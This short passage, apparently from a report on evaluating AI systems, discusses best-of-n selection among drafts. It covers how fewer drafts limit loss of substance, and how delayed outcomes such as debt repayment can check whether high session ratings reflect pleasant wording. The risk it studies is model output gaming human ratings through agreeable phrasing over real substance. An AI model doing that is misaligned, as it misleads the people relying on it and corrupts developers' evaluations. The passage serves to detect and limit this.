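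Developers can also weaken the selection by choosing from fewer drafts. Using four instead of 16 would reduce the loss of substance in the bad case from 0.22 to 0.13, but would also reduce the gain in the good case from 1.25 to 0.73. Weaker selection makes sense when nobody yet knows which case applies.

Delayed outcomes, such as whether the debtor paid or whether people still support a statement six months later, are the hardest to fake with pleasant wording, but they are slow to measure. If a developer replaces its model every two months, the six-month results will apply to a version three releases old. They can still be used to check the early scores. If agreements that people rated highly at the end of the session broke down as often as the others, the developer should stop using that rating to choose between new versions.
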